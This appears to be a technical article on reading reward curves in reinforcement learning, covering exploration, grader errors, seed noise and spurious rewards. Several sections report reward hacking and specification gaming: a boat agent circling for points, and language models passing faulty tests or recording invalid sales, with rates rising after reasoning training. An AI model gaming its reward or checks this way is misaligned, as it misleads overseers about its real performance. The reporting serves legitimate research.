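The last remedy is to leave the reward unchanged and make success more likely. Andrychowicz and colleagues started half of the robot's attempts at one task with the box already in its gripper. *Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly adds hints to a language model's prompt during training.

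### Montezuma's Revenge

For years the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge was the standard test of these ideas. According to *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017), to earn the first points an agent must climb down a ladder, jump to a pole and then to a platform, climb down again, jump over an enemy, climb another ladder and take a key. In 2015, DQN scored 0 after 200 million frames. In 2016, Bellemare and colleagues added a bonus based on estimated visit counts, which raised the average score to 3,700.

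RND averaged 8,152 points in October 2018, compared with 4,753 for an average human player. Burda and colleagues also tested an agent that received a bonus for failing to predict the next screen. It went back and forth between two rooms, because the game sometimes repeated its last action at random and it could never predict whether one more step would take it into the next room. It scored 400, while an agent with no bonus scored 2,497.

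*Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues, 2019) compared several bonuses using the same learning algorithm and giving each 200 million frames. The 2016 bonus reached about 5,000 points and matched the newer ones. On five of six hard games, the bonuses did no better than taking occasional random actions, and on easier games they usually hurt performance. The comparison left out other techniques that had contributed to RND's original score. Still, the results suggest that better learning algorithms and longer training produced much of the apparent progress in exploration.

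Changing where exploration starts produced a larger jump in scores. Go-Explore (2019) introduced an algorithm that keeps an archive of the situations it has reached. It picks one, returns to it by restoring the saved state of the game, and explores from there with random actions. Afterwards it trains a policy on the best sequences. In the 2020 version by Ecoffet and colleagues, this policy averaged 43,791 points. When the archive also used game-specific information such as the player's room and keys, the average was 1,731,645, above the human record of 1.2 million. Few real environments allow an agent to return instantly to a saved state, so these scores aren't directly comparable with RND's.

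Later work mostly reduced the amount of training needed for exploration. *Agent57* (2020) reports a score of 9,352. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) reports that its agent, MEME, scored 12,437 points after a billion frames, compared with only 200 for Agent57 at that stage. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) rewards the agent for improving its predictions instead of for making prediction errors, and its agent began scoring within 20 million steps, compared with 50 million for RND.

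### Language models that start from zero

In October 2025, Prakash and Buvanesh published *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, a study of a language model that never solves its task at the start of training. The model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, received a list of the connections in a star-shaped graph with ten branches of ten nodes each. It had to write out the path from the centre to a given node at the end of one branch. A model that picked a branch at random and copied it correctly would succeed one time in ten, so this model must have had some difficulty beyond choosing the right branch.

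They tried four methods, and all of them stayed at 0% on the test:

- **Dr. GRPO** scores only the final answer, so every advantage was zero.
- **VinePPO** scores each step by how much it changes the model's chance of finishing correctly, which it estimates by sampling several continuations. Since no continuation succeeded, the estimated chance was zero before and after every step.
- **Rewarding Progress** scores steps in a similar way but uses a second model, the *prover*, to finish the answer. With the standard prover, the continuations also failed.
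- **Best-of-N-aware finetuning** rewards the model for getting at least one of N attempts right, which should encourage variety. When failure is almost certain, its penalties become very large, and the model began repeating characters. A stronger penalty for drift prevented this but didn't lead to any successes.

Prakash and Buvanesh then gave Rewarding Progress better provers, which could solve about 65% and 85% of the hard graphs. About half or more of the steps now had a nonzero advantage, so the model got frequent feedback, but it still failed and its answers often broke down into repetition. The researchers suspect that the provers were so different from the model that a step that helped a prover didn't help the model.

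The researchers solved this by adding easier graphs to the training data while still using Dr. GRPO. When they added an equal share of graphs with five branches of five nodes, the model learned to solve the hard ones. But the easier graphs had to require the skills needed for the hard ones. When the easier graphs had only two branches, the model learned to check two branches and then answer. When the branches were only two nodes long, it learned to look up the answer directly instead of learning to backtrack. A mixture of all four sizes worked, so the researchers recommend including every available difficulty instead of trying to guess the right one.

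The 65% prover helps explain why this works. Prakash and Buvanesh had trained it only on the five-branch graphs, so it learned to solve most of the hard graphs without being rewarded on them. Once a model can solve hard graphs, ordinary outcome rewards can reinforce its successes.

All four methods did work on graphs with three branches of three nodes, which the untrained model solved about 20% of the time, so a simple programming error is unlikely to explain the failures. However, the study used one small model and one kind of puzzle, and deliberately excluded training on worked solutions. Its findings also don't apply to tasks where success is merely rare, since all four methods can use an occasional success.

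### Reading a flat curve

A reward curve that stays near zero looks the same whatever the cause, so finding the cause requires other measurements:

| Possible cause | Test | Result that points to this cause |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Broken grader | Run known correct solutions through the grader | Some score 0 |
| No exploration | Stop training and sample many attempts | No successes, and attempts much alike |
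| No learning | Train on an easier version that the agent sometimes solves | Rewards vary, but success doesn't rise |
| Progress below the threshold | Track correct steps, or success on shorter versions | These rise while the reward stays flat |

The grader is the easiest thing to check. In the graph study, it read only the path inside a box that the prompt told the model to use, so a correct path outside the box would have scored 0. The test solutions should therefore be in the format the model actually produces. Reading some of the answers that scored 0 also helps.

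A test of exploration needs enough sampled attempts to detect rare successes. If 300 independent attempts all fail, the true success rate is probably below 1%, because a model with a 1% rate would fail all 300 only about 5% of the time. Ruling out a rate of one in a thousand with the same confidence takes about 3,000 attempts.

DQN's score of 0 on Montezuma's Revenge may have been partly a failure to learn from rare successes, as well as a failure to explore. Burda and colleagues note that a random player finds the first key once every few hundred thousand steps. At that rate, it would have found the key many times in the 200 million frames that DQN played. They also note that later agents scored about 2,500 without any special exploration method.

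Progress below the threshold is common when a task has many steps that all have to be right. For the 20-choice lock, the success rate depends on the accuracy of each choice as follows:

| Accuracy per choice | Success rate | Groups of eight with a success |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 0.0001% | 0.0008% |
| 70% | 0.08% | 0.6% |
| 80% | 1.2% | 9% |
| 90% | 12% | 65% |
| 95% | 36% | 97% |

An agent that improves from 50% to 80% accuracy per choice has learned a lot, but its reward curve has barely moved. Improving from 80% to 95% raises its success rate from about 1% to 36%. Rewards on the full lock can't easily drive the early improvement because the agent almost never succeeds, but training on shorter locks could.

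*On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) proves that when training mixes short and long problems, reward on the longer ones stays near zero for a long time and then rises quickly, while training on the shorter ones continues to improve the features that both use. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) reports long plateaus followed by sudden rises in two language models, on tasks that included writing code to simulate bouncing balls. A flat reward curve therefore doesn't prove that training has failed, though in most cases nothing guarantees a later rise. Rising success on shorter versions of the task is a better reason to continue training than the mere possibility that reward will jump.

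A reward curve can also be flat well above zero. When Prakash and Buvanesh mixed hard graphs with graphs that were too easy, the average reward levelled off near 0.5 because the model was solving the easy half and almost none of the hard half. Plotting the reward separately for each difficulty shows this.

*Train Less, Learn More* (2026) reports a correlation of −0.86 across training checkpoints between performance and the share of problems on which every sampled answer fails. Some of this correlation is automatic, since a better model fails completely on fewer problems. The share is still useful alongside the average reward because it shows how much of the training data produces no successes.

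### When a bonus looks like progress

If the plotted reward includes a bonus, the curve can rise without any progress on the task. Suppose an attempt lasts 100 steps and earns no task reward, but the novelty bonus averages 0.01 per step, for a total of 1. If the agent learns to find more unusual screens and the bonus rises to 0.05 per step, the total rises to 5, although the agent still hasn't completed the task. Later the agent may start earning a task reward of 3 per attempt while the bonus falls back to 0.01 per step. The total then falls to 4, even though the agent has begun to succeed at the task.

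Ecoffet and colleagues saw the first of these problems in a task where a robot arm had to put an object on a shelf. They trained one agent with a count-based bonus, which it could earn by touching the object. After a billion frames, the agent hadn't learned to grasp the object reliably and had never earned the task reward.

A high bonus doesn't show that the agent has learned much about its environment. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026) describe a machine with an alarm that may ring one day. At the start, the agent can either find out whether the alarm will ever ring or turn on a display of random digits and colours. The display follows a known rule, so watching it reveals nothing new. They prove that an agent following the best policy for certain count-based or prediction-error bonuses turns on the display. In the count-based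 case, this holds once the agent is scored over at least 64 steps. The result concerns ideal policies for specific bonuses, so it doesn't show how often trained agents make this mistake.

The simplest precaution is to plot the task reward and each bonus separately, and to test the final policy on the task reward alone. Even then, a rising task score doesn't prove that the task reward caused the improvement. Burda and colleagues trained agents on Montezuma's Revenge with only the RND bonus, and their game scores still rose, to a best of 6,700 in four out of five runs of one version. Picking up keys and opening doors earns points and also leads to new rooms, which earn the bonus.

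## What does a rising reward curve show?

A reward curve plots an agent's average reward per attempt at each stage of training, usually smoothed to show the trend. If the curve rises, the agent may have become better at the task. Or it may have learned only the particular problems in its training set, or found a way to get reward from the grader without doing the task. Some rises are due to chance, and all of these causes can contribute to the same curve.

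### What goes into the average

Every update changes the policy, so each point on the curve describes a different policy, which still acts partly at random. In the five-cell corridor with γ = 0.9, a policy that steps right 60% of the time has an average return of 0.40 from cell 1, and one that always steps right has a return of 0.729. As training moves the first policy towards the second, the curve rises by about 80%. But stepping right was already the most likely move in every cell, so a user who always took the policy's most likely move would see no improvement.

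The reward curve can also move because the training tasks change. Suppose a language model solves half of its training problems 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time, for an average reward of 0.5. If the training code drops the easy problems, the average falls to 0.1, although the model is no worse. Other filters raise the average. At a success rate of 10%, about 43% of groups of eight answers contain no correct answer, and discarding those groups before computing the average raises it from 0.1 to about 0.18. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) includes such filters in its training recipe, ScaleRL.

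Smoothing a reward curve hides sudden changes. A common method sets each plotted value to 99% of the previous plotted value plus 1% of the new reward. If the average reward drops suddenly from 0.6 to 0.2, the plotted line is still at about 0.44 fifty steps later.

Even an accurate reward curve shows only how well the agent performs on its training tasks. An agent that practises on a lock with 20 binary choices can learn the combination and open that lock every time, but entering the same combination on a different lock always fails. To find out whether an agent has learned more than its training tasks, researchers have to test it on other tasks.

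### How much of the rise is noise?

Suppose a training step uses 128 problems with eight answers each, and the model's true success rate is 50%. Chance alone gives the measured success rate a standard deviation of 1.6 to 4.4 percentage points, depending on how much the problems differ in difficulty. Averaging over many steps reduces this noise but can't remove differences between training runs.

A *random seed* is the number that starts a program's random-number generator, which sets such things as the network's initial parameters and the agent's exploratory moves. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017), Henderson, Islam and colleagues trained a simulated two-legged robot called HalfCheetah ten times, changing only the seed. They split the runs into two sets of five and averaged each set. The two average curves looked as if they came from different algorithms, and the difference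 was statistically significant (p = 0.0016). Ten runs can form two sets of five in 126 ways, and the paper shows only one, so the result shows that a misleading split can happen but not how often. Even so, *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018) notes that every deep reinforcement learning paper in Henderson and colleagues' review had used five seeds or fewer.

An algorithm's returns also depend on how it is coded. Henderson and colleagues ran three published implementations of one algorithm, TRPO, on HalfCheetah with the same network size. The average returns were 1,939, 834 and 205.

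In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) studied how often luck decides a comparison between algorithms. They ran each of five algorithms 100 times on Atari 100k, a benchmark of 26 games that gives the agent two to three hours of play in each. Then they drew smaller sets from these runs to see what a team with less computing power might have reported. Most papers on this benchmark had used three or five runs and compared the median score across games. Agarwal and colleagues found that a reliable median takes 50 to 100 runs. When they compared an algorithm with a copy of itself whose scores they had raised by 10%, they needed 100 runs to show the improvement convincingly.

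Since few teams can afford that, they recommend reporting an interval instead of a single number, using a method called the *stratified bootstrap*:

1. For each game, draw as many runs as the team has, at random and with replacement, so that some runs appear twice and others not at all.
2. Compute the summary score from these runs.
3. Repeat many times and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

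For the summary score they prefer the *interquartile mean*, which drops the highest and lowest quarters of all the scores and averages the rest. A few extreme games can dominate an ordinary mean, while a median doesn't change even if the agent scores zero on nearly half the games. Bootstrap intervals are still too narrow when there are very few runs, such as three.

Agarwal and colleagues also object to reporting the best score from any point in training. If an agent's true score never changes and 50 independent evaluations scatter around it with a standard deviation of 2 points, the highest will exceed the true score by about 4.5 points on average. On Atari 100k, the algorithm CURL appeared to beat an older one, DER, partly because CURL's scores came from a procedure of this kind. When the researchers scored DER the same way, its result was far higher than CURL's published one.

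An interval around the average still doesn't show what to expect from one run. In *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Tanaka and Mahmood (2026) trained agents 100 times on each of 59 simulated control tasks. About 30% of the PPO runs failed on a task where the agent has to swing up a pendulum. Failures like these may not be visible in a plot of the average. Suppose 70 runs score 1 and 30 score 0. The mean is 0.7, with a standard error of about 0.05. Even a band of one standard deviation around the mean extends from 0.24 to 1.16, so it excludes every failed run. Tanaka and Mahmood suggest highlighting the individual curves at the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles. Individual curves also show whether learning was gradual, which an average curve may not, because runs that jump at different times can average out to a smooth rise.

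### Noise in language-model training

Training a large language model is expensive, and many papers report a single run. *Decoupling Perception from Description* (2026), which uses GRPO to train a model to describe time series, trained each configuration once and notes that its confidence intervals don't cover variation between training runs. That variation can be the larger part of the error. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) repeated its fine-tuning with different seeds and kept everything else the same. Variation between runs was about twice as large as the sampling error that papers usually report, and the researchers concluded that they had been reporting differences too small for their method to detect.

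Larger models may vary less between seeds. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) trained models to write code, with three seeds per setting. The standard deviation of pass@1 was about half a point or less for models with 32 billion parameters and 0.7 to 1 point for models with 7 billion. If the standard deviation is 1 point, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of 1.4 points, so a one-point gain from one run of each method is weak evidence.

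Small tests also add noise. AIME 2024 has 30 questions, so one more correct answer raises the score by 3.3 percentage points. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) tested nine models 20 times each without retraining them, and pass@1 varied by 5 to 15 percentage points between seeds. The paper calls these figures standard deviations, but if the answers to 30 questions are independent, the score's standard deviation can't exceed about 9 points, so the largest figures may be ranges.

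Some reward curves are regular enough to extrapolate. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey that its writers have since updated, gives the formula that Khatri and colleagues used for ScaleRL:

r = r₀ + (A − r₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

Here C is the amount of computation, r₀ the starting reward, A the ceiling, C_mid the computation at which half the gain has occurred, and B controls how sharply the curve rises. Suppose r₀ is 0.2, A is 0.6, B is 1 and C_mid is 2,000 GPU-hours. The predicted reward is 0.52 at 8,000 GPU-hours and 0.556 at 16,000. Khatri and colleagues fitted their curves to the first 8,000 GPU-hours, and the predictions for 16,000 closely matched the results. They used three independent runs to decide how large a difference between two fitted curves had to be to take it seriously. A good fit makes the reward predictable, but a model steadily learning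 to fool its grader could also produce a smooth curve.

### Errors in the grader

A grader can reject a correct answer (a *false negative*) or accept a wrong one (a *false positive*). For a right-or-wrong grader, the average reward is

measured success = true success × (1 − false-negative rate) + true failure × false-positive rate

Suppose a model answers 40% of problems correctly, and the grader rejects 20% of correct answers and accepts 5% of wrong ones. The curve shows 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.05, or 35%. The table shows what happens when one or two of these numbers change:

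| Situation | True success | False-negative rate | False-positive rate | Reward curve |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 40% | 20% | 5% | 35% |
| The model gets better at the task | 60% | 20% | 5% | 50% |
| The model learns to trigger false positives | 40% | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| The model learns the grader's preferred format | 40% | 0% | 5% | 43% |
| The model triggers false positives and gets worse | 30% | 20% | 30% | 45% |

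If the grader's error rates stay fixed, the curve moves in the same direction as true accuracy, though in this example a true gain of 10 points appears as 7.5. But training can change the error rates, because GRPO reinforces a wrong answer that the grader accepts just as it reinforces a correct one. A false-positive rate measured before training may therefore be far too low afterwards.

False negatives can be common even in mathematics, where checking an answer looks easy. Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *TinyV*, had a 7-billion-parameter model answer each of about 250,000 problems four times and graded the answers with Prime Verifier, a widely used rule-based program. The program rejected 226,000 answers that were in the required format. Two other language models checked these, and both judged 87,000 (38.5%) to be correct. When the researchers reviewed 200 of the 87,000 by hand, they disagreed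 with the models on one. Most of the program's mistakes involved ordinary words in the answer, differences in formatting, or different notation for the same thing, such as an interval in place of an inequality.

The 38.5% is the share of rejected answers that were correct, but the formula needs the false-negative rate, which is the share of correct answers that the grader rejects. In the first row of the table, the false-negative rate is 20%, but only 12% of rejected answers (8 of every 65) are correct. For Prime Verifier, the four answers per problem make about a million in total. Its false-negative rate was at least about 10%, which is the rate if every answer outside the 226,000 was correct and accepted.

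Xu and colleagues then followed the errors through training with GRPO. On average, about 20% of all sampled answers were correct ones that the program had rejected, so the reward curve understated true success by about 20 points, ignoring false positives. Early in training, the program found no correct answer for 50% of the problems, when the true figure was 35%, so the model missed chances to learn from its correct answers. These rates may be unusually high because the researchers had picked training problems on which the program accepted one answer in four, which would tend to select problems it grades badly. They also found that models trained on problems with easily checked answers did poorly on problems whose answers are hard to check, a weakness that a reward curve for the training problems would not show.

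### A high score without finishing the race

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners by circling in a lagoon and repeatedly hitting three targets that kept reappearing. The agent caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but it scored 20% more than human players on average without finishing the course. The scoring code worked correctly, but it did not directly reward progress around the course. The researchers had assumed that the score would reflect the aim of finishing the race, and they included the game in an internal benchmark for racing games.

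DeepMind (2020) attributes the failure to a shaping reward that wasn't potential-based, which made circling the best policy. The agent did improve under the scoring rule, but also plotting the number of races it finished would have revealed the problem.

### When the proxy and the true reward part

A *proxy reward* is the reward used in training in place of the true reward, which is what the designers care about. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how proxy and true rewards diverge in RLHF. Collecting enough human judgments was too expensive, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model, the "gold" model, in place of people. They had it label 100,000 pairs of responses and trained smaller proxy models on the labels. Then they optimised a language model against a proxy and recorded both scores. The proxy score kept rising, while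 the gold score rose and then fell, an effect they called *overoptimisation*.

They measured the amount of optimisation by d, the square root of the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, which is a measure of how far the model's output probabilities have moved from where they started. The gold score followed a different formula for each of the two methods they tried:

- Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)
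- Best-of-n sampling: R = d(α − βd)

In best-of-n sampling, the model's parameters don't change. The model writes n responses and the user keeps the one with the highest proxy score. In both formulas, α sets the initial gain and β sets how quickly the proxy's errors reduce it. For example, if α = 1 and β = 0.2 in best-of-n sampling, the gold score peaks at 1.25 when d = 2.5, or about 1,400 responses. At d = 5, no gain remains. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, then tested it successfully on n = 60,000.

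The proxy score overstates the gain even before the peak. Suppose the proxy score equals the gold score plus independent noise, and the gold score and the noise are normally distributed with equal variance. A response that scores 2 points above average on the proxy is then, on average, only 1 point above average on the gold score, because selecting for high proxy scores also selects for noise that happens to be high. This kind of noise would slow the growth of the gold score but not make it fall, so the fall needs another explanation, such as the policy reaching unusual responses that the proxy scores very inaccurately.

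Larger proxies trained on more comparisons gave better gold scores. Penalizing drift from the original model helped no more than stopping training early, although the researchers warn that this may depend on their settings. Their models were from the GPT-3 series and the gold model was itself only a stand-in for human judgment, so their values of α and β don't carry over to current systems.

In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) studied how the safe amount of optimisation depends on the preference data. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 300,000 comparisons. They found that the true gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that training allows. Once K exceeds log M, up to a constant, moving further from the original model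 no longer raises the achievable gain and risks overoptimisation. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log M, which raises the limit on the gain by only about 41%. They derived the law from a simplified model in which the rewards of different responses are independent, but it also fitted their experiments closely.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues, in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give a definition of when such a split is possible. Let J₁(π) and J₂(π) be the expected returns of policy π under two reward functions. The pair is *hackable* if there are two policies π and π′ in the set under consideration such that

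J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and its owner values each clean room at 1. If the proxy rewards only the attic, the proxy and the true reward form a hackable pair, because cleaning the attic alone earns more proxy reward than cleaning the other two rooms but less true reward. If the proxy rewards the attic and the bedroom, the pair is unhackable as long as the robot makes a definite choice about each room.

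The pair becomes hackable if the robot can act at random. Suppose it cleans the attic and the bedroom with probability 0.6 each and never cleans the kitchen. Its proxy and true rewards both average 1.2. Always cleaning just the attic and the kitchen gives a lower proxy reward of 1 but a higher true reward of 2. This is an instance of the 2022 theorem on approximate reward functions, which covers all policies that can act at random, including language models.

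The definition is strict, since a single pair of policies is enough to make a proxy reward hackable, even if training never moves between them. Skalse and colleagues cite experiments in which Pan and colleagues trained agents on hand-built proxy rewards in nine settings and found reward hacking in five.

### How often trained models exploit their instructions

*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, May 2026) tests for this behaviour in finished language models. The paper defines *specification gaming* as actions that score well but that the developers or users didn't intend. In one of its eight settings, a model is asked to write code that passes a set of tests, one of which expects a wrong output. The model is allowed to give up, so if it passes every test, it has gamed the specification. In another, a sales assistant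 can reach its quota only by recording an invalid sale.

Every frontier model tested gamed the specification at least sometimes in most of the settings. Grok 4 had the highest average rate, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 had the lowest. Developers have since released newer models, so the ranking is out of date.

The comparison most relevant to reward curves used four pairs of open models, each a model before and after reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. In every pair, the rate was higher after training, by between 32% and 170%. These increases are relative, so a 170% increase would raise a rate from 10% to 27%. Averaged over the pairs, the rate rose by 301% in the coding settings and 43% in the others.

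This is good evidence that reasoning training is associated with specification gaming, but the cause is less clear. Some earlier models couldn't get far enough in the harder settings to exploit them, so part of the increase may come from greater ability. The researchers also couldn't tell whether the frontier models' training had rewarded similar exploits, because they couldn't inspect it. Why a model games specifications, and whether it is pursuing reward at all, are separate questions.

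Asking the models not to use a particular exploit reduced the rate for all of them except Claude Sonnet 3.7, which started low. The request brought the rate close to zero in the sales setting but made less difference in the coding settings. A developer also has to know about an exploit to forbid it.

### What to measure alongside the curve

The most useful addition to a reward curve is a second score that the training doesn't use. Researchers can get one by regularly testing saved copies of the model on a fixed set of new problems, with fixed sampling settings and a more careful grader. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a self-published book about training models on one or a few GPUs, mentions a run in which the reward rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. The second score has to be precise enough to trust. In another of the book's examples, a ranking based on 36 test samples changed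 when the test grew to 500.

An audit of the grader can show whether its errors are growing. At several points in training, someone checks a random sample of the accepted answers and a random sample of the rejected ones. If m is the measured success rate, a is the share of accepted answers that are wrong and b is the share of rejected answers that are correct, then

true success = m(1 − a) + (1 − m)b

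In the table's third row, where the model triggers false positives, a is 36% and b is 16%. The formula gives 0.5 × 0.64 + 0.5 × 0.16 = 40%, the true success rate. At the start a was 9%, so the audit would show that a larger share of the rewarded answers were now wrong. A sample of 100 accepted answers is enough to tell 9% from 36%, but not 9% from 12%.

Researchers can test for exploitation more directly with tasks that can't be done honestly. If they include a few coding problems with a faulty test, as Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues did, every full score on those problems is a false positive. They should keep these problems out of training, because the rewards would otherwise teach the model to exploit them. These problems reveal only the exploits their designers thought of, so researchers also need to read some of the highest-scoring attempts.

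Plotting each part of the reward separately helps here, as it does with novelty bonuses. When the reward rises but test results fall, Verma first checks the reward's components and audits the model's behaviour. Response length and KL divergence from the original model are also easy to record, and a sudden change in either is a reason to look at the answers.

Repeating the run with different random seeds shows whether the improvement is larger than the noise. Two or three more seeds are a start, preferably with every run plotted. A control run with random rewards is also useful, because some language models improve even then. If a model's true accuracy rises just as much in the control, the content of the reward can't explain the improvement.

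## Did the reward teach the skill or bring out one the model had?

In June 2025, researchers found that random rewards could improve a popular language model almost as much as correct ones. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO for 300 steps and varied only the rule that assigned the reward. The untrained model solved 49.4% of MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. Accuracy rose under every rule:

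| What earned a reward of 1 | Gain (percentage points) |
| --- | --- |
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The untrained model's most common answer in 64 attempts | 27.1 |
| A common wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Heads on a coin flip | 21.4 |
| Any answer written in the required box | 13.8 |

For the wrong-answer rule, the researchers kept only questions on which the model's most common answer was wrong, and rewarded that answer. They suspect that many of these answers were nearly right and that the rule therefore still rewarded mostly sound reasoning. The coin flips can't have helped in this way, because they didn't depend on the response. Rewarding 70%, 30% or even 0.1% of responses at random also led to large gains.

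The gap was wider on AIME 2025, whose questions are newer than the models' training data. Correct rewards had a clear advantage there, while the other rules changed accuracy by −0.4 to +4.5 points.

Shao and colleagues repeated the experiment on eight more models. Two general-purpose Qwen2.5 models improved clearly under every rule except the coin flip. Llama 3 and OLMo 2 models mostly stayed flat or got worse under the coin-flip and wrong-answer rules, and the OLMo 2 models improved substantially only with correct rewards. The same reward can therefore have opposite effects on different models, so its effect must depend partly on what a model learned earlier.

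### A habit the model already had

Qwen2.5-Math-7B often writes Python code while solving a problem, although it can't run the code and has to predict the output. Before training, 65% of its answers included code, and 60.9% of those were correct, compared with 28% of the answers without code. Training with coin-flip rewards raised the share of answers with code to 95.6%.

To test whether this habit caused the gains, the researchers made the untrained model begin every answer with a statement that it would use Python. Its accuracy rose from 49.4% to 64.4%. The same opening lowered the accuracy of Llama3.1-8B-Instruct from 36.8% to 15.2%. In another test, the researchers rewarded boxed answers only when the response contained no Python, and the gain from rewarding boxed answers disappeared. Rewarding wrong answers still raised accuracy on MATH-500 with Python excluded, so other changes, such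 as less repetition, probably mattered too.

With correct rewards, by contrast, the model used code more at first, then less as it became more accurate in plain language. The final scores from correct and coin-flip rewards were fairly close, but the model seems to have learned something from correct rewards that it didn't from coin flips.

### Clipping, accuracy or leaked answers?

GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward from each response's reward, so a reward assigned by coin flip is as likely to penalise a response as to reinforce it, and the average update is zero. Shao and colleagues point out that the fact that most rewarded answers were right can't explain an improvement, because most penalised answers were right too.

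But behaviour can change on average even if the updates average to zero. Suppose a model uses some method 10% of the time, and training raises or lowers that method's logit by 1 with equal probability. The model then uses the method 23% or 4% of the time, for an average of about 14%. The same step lowers the average for a method used 90% of the time. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) give the general calculation, note that the change isn't guaranteed to be an improvement, and review three more specific explanations.

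In a February 2026 revision of their paper, Shao and colleagues argue that GRPO can amplify existing habits without useful rewards because of *clipping*, a rule that cancels a token's update once its probability has moved too far. If the limit is 20%, a token that starts at a probability of 0.01 stops gaining from rewards at 0.012 and stops losing from penalties at 0.008. A token that starts at 0.9 stops losing from penalties at 0.72, but the rule never cuts off its rewards because its probability would have to reach 1.08, which is impossible. Since rewards and penalties are equally common, clipping on balance favours tokens that were already likely.

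In one study, random rewards brought no reliable improvement over 650 steps when clipping was off, although some runs improved by chance. In a set of 30 random-reward runs by Mao and colleagues, clipping never took effect, yet five runs gained more than 10 points. Clipping may make improvement more likely, but it isn't necessary.

In *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025), Chen, Li and colleagues argue that clipping mainly changes entropy, and that accuracy can improve whether entropy rises or falls. They emphasise how accurate the model already is, because random rewards do harm when they reinforce wrong answers, and an accurate model produces fewer of those. This explains why accurate models might suffer less, but it doesn't by itself explain why any model improves, since random rewards also penalise many of an accurate model's right answers.

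The third explanation is that the test problems had leaked into the model's training data, and random rewards made it more likely to recite the answers. In *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), Wu, Zhang and colleagues found signs that this had happened with Qwen2.5. Mao and colleagues report that Wu and Zhang's team then generated new arithmetic problems, on which correct rewards produced lasting gains but random and wrong ones did not.

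In *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026), Yan, Li and colleagues look for memorised answers inside the network. They selected questions that a model got wrong before training and right afterwards, and treated these as leaked. They argue that the middle layers retrieve a stored answer and later layers adapt to it. The selection alone can't show that an answer was memorised, because a model that had learned to solve the problem would also go from wrong to right. They also found smaller gains on LiveMathBench and tentatively attribute them to better formatting or unused ability.

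Leaked answers probably explain part of Qwen's improvement on familiar tests, and the small gains on AIME 2025 fit this. But Qwen2.5-Math-7B also stays accurate when researchers change the numbers in familiar problems, which it couldn't do by reciting stored answers. Mao and colleagues found large gains from random rewards on newly generated problems too, though only in some runs.

### Same answers, same coin flips

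Mao and colleagues mainly studied OLMo-2 7B, whose developers publish *checkpoints*, copies of the model saved throughout its training. They compared a checkpoint from the end of pre-training, which used mostly web text, with one from early in mid-training, which used a selected mix of data including school-level mathematics.

Each checkpoint wrote four answers to each of 500 arithmetic word problems. The researchers assigned coin-flip rewards to the answers and trained both checkpoints on each set, without clipping. They did this 16 times with new answers and new coin flips, and tested the results on 200 other problems:

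| Answers written by | Checkpoint trained | Starting score | Best run | Mean gain (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pre-training checkpoint | Pre-training | 2.5% | 9.5% | 0.6 |
| Pre-training checkpoint | Mid-training | 13.5% | 80.0% | 4.5 |
| Mid-training checkpoint | Pre-training | 2.5% | 14.0% | 2.9 |
| Mid-training checkpoint | Mid-training | 13.5% | 57.0% | 13.7 |

When both checkpoints learn from the same answers and coin flips, the same number of wrong answers is rewarded in each case. Chen and colleagues' explanation therefore can't account for the difference between the checkpoints, although it may help explain why it matters who wrote the answers.

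The evidence that the mid-training checkpoint *improves* more is weaker than it looks from the best runs. Without the run that reached 80%, its mean gain on the pre-training checkpoint's answers would have been 0.4 points instead of 4.5. In nine of those 16 pairs, the pre-training checkpoint did better relative to its starting score. Only one of the researchers' six preplanned statistical tests remained significant after they corrected for multiple tests. In that test, which used the same answers, the mid-training checkpoint's score changed more, whether up or down, by an average of 13.6 points compared with 1.8 for the pre-training checkpoint.

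The starting scores also depend on how the scoring program finds the answer. The pre-training checkpoint often invented another question after answering the first, and the program could pick a number from the invented one. When the researchers scored only the text before the next question, this checkpoint started at 41.5% instead of 2.5%, and lost 13 or 20 points on average, depending on who wrote the answers. The mid-training checkpoint started at 14.5% and gained about 24 points. The two checkpoints still respond differently, but the pre-training checkpoint no longer looks unresponsive.

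### Reachability

Mao and colleagues use the term *reachability* for how far, and how readily, a model can improve from its current state under stated limits on the training method, information and budget:

Reach(θ₀) = max E[J(θ_B)]

Here θ₀ is the starting model, θ_B is the model after training with budget B, and J is a model's test score. E averages over the randomness of training, and the maximum is over the permitted training methods. The reachable improvement is at least as large as the expected gain from any one permitted method, such as training with coin-flip rewards.

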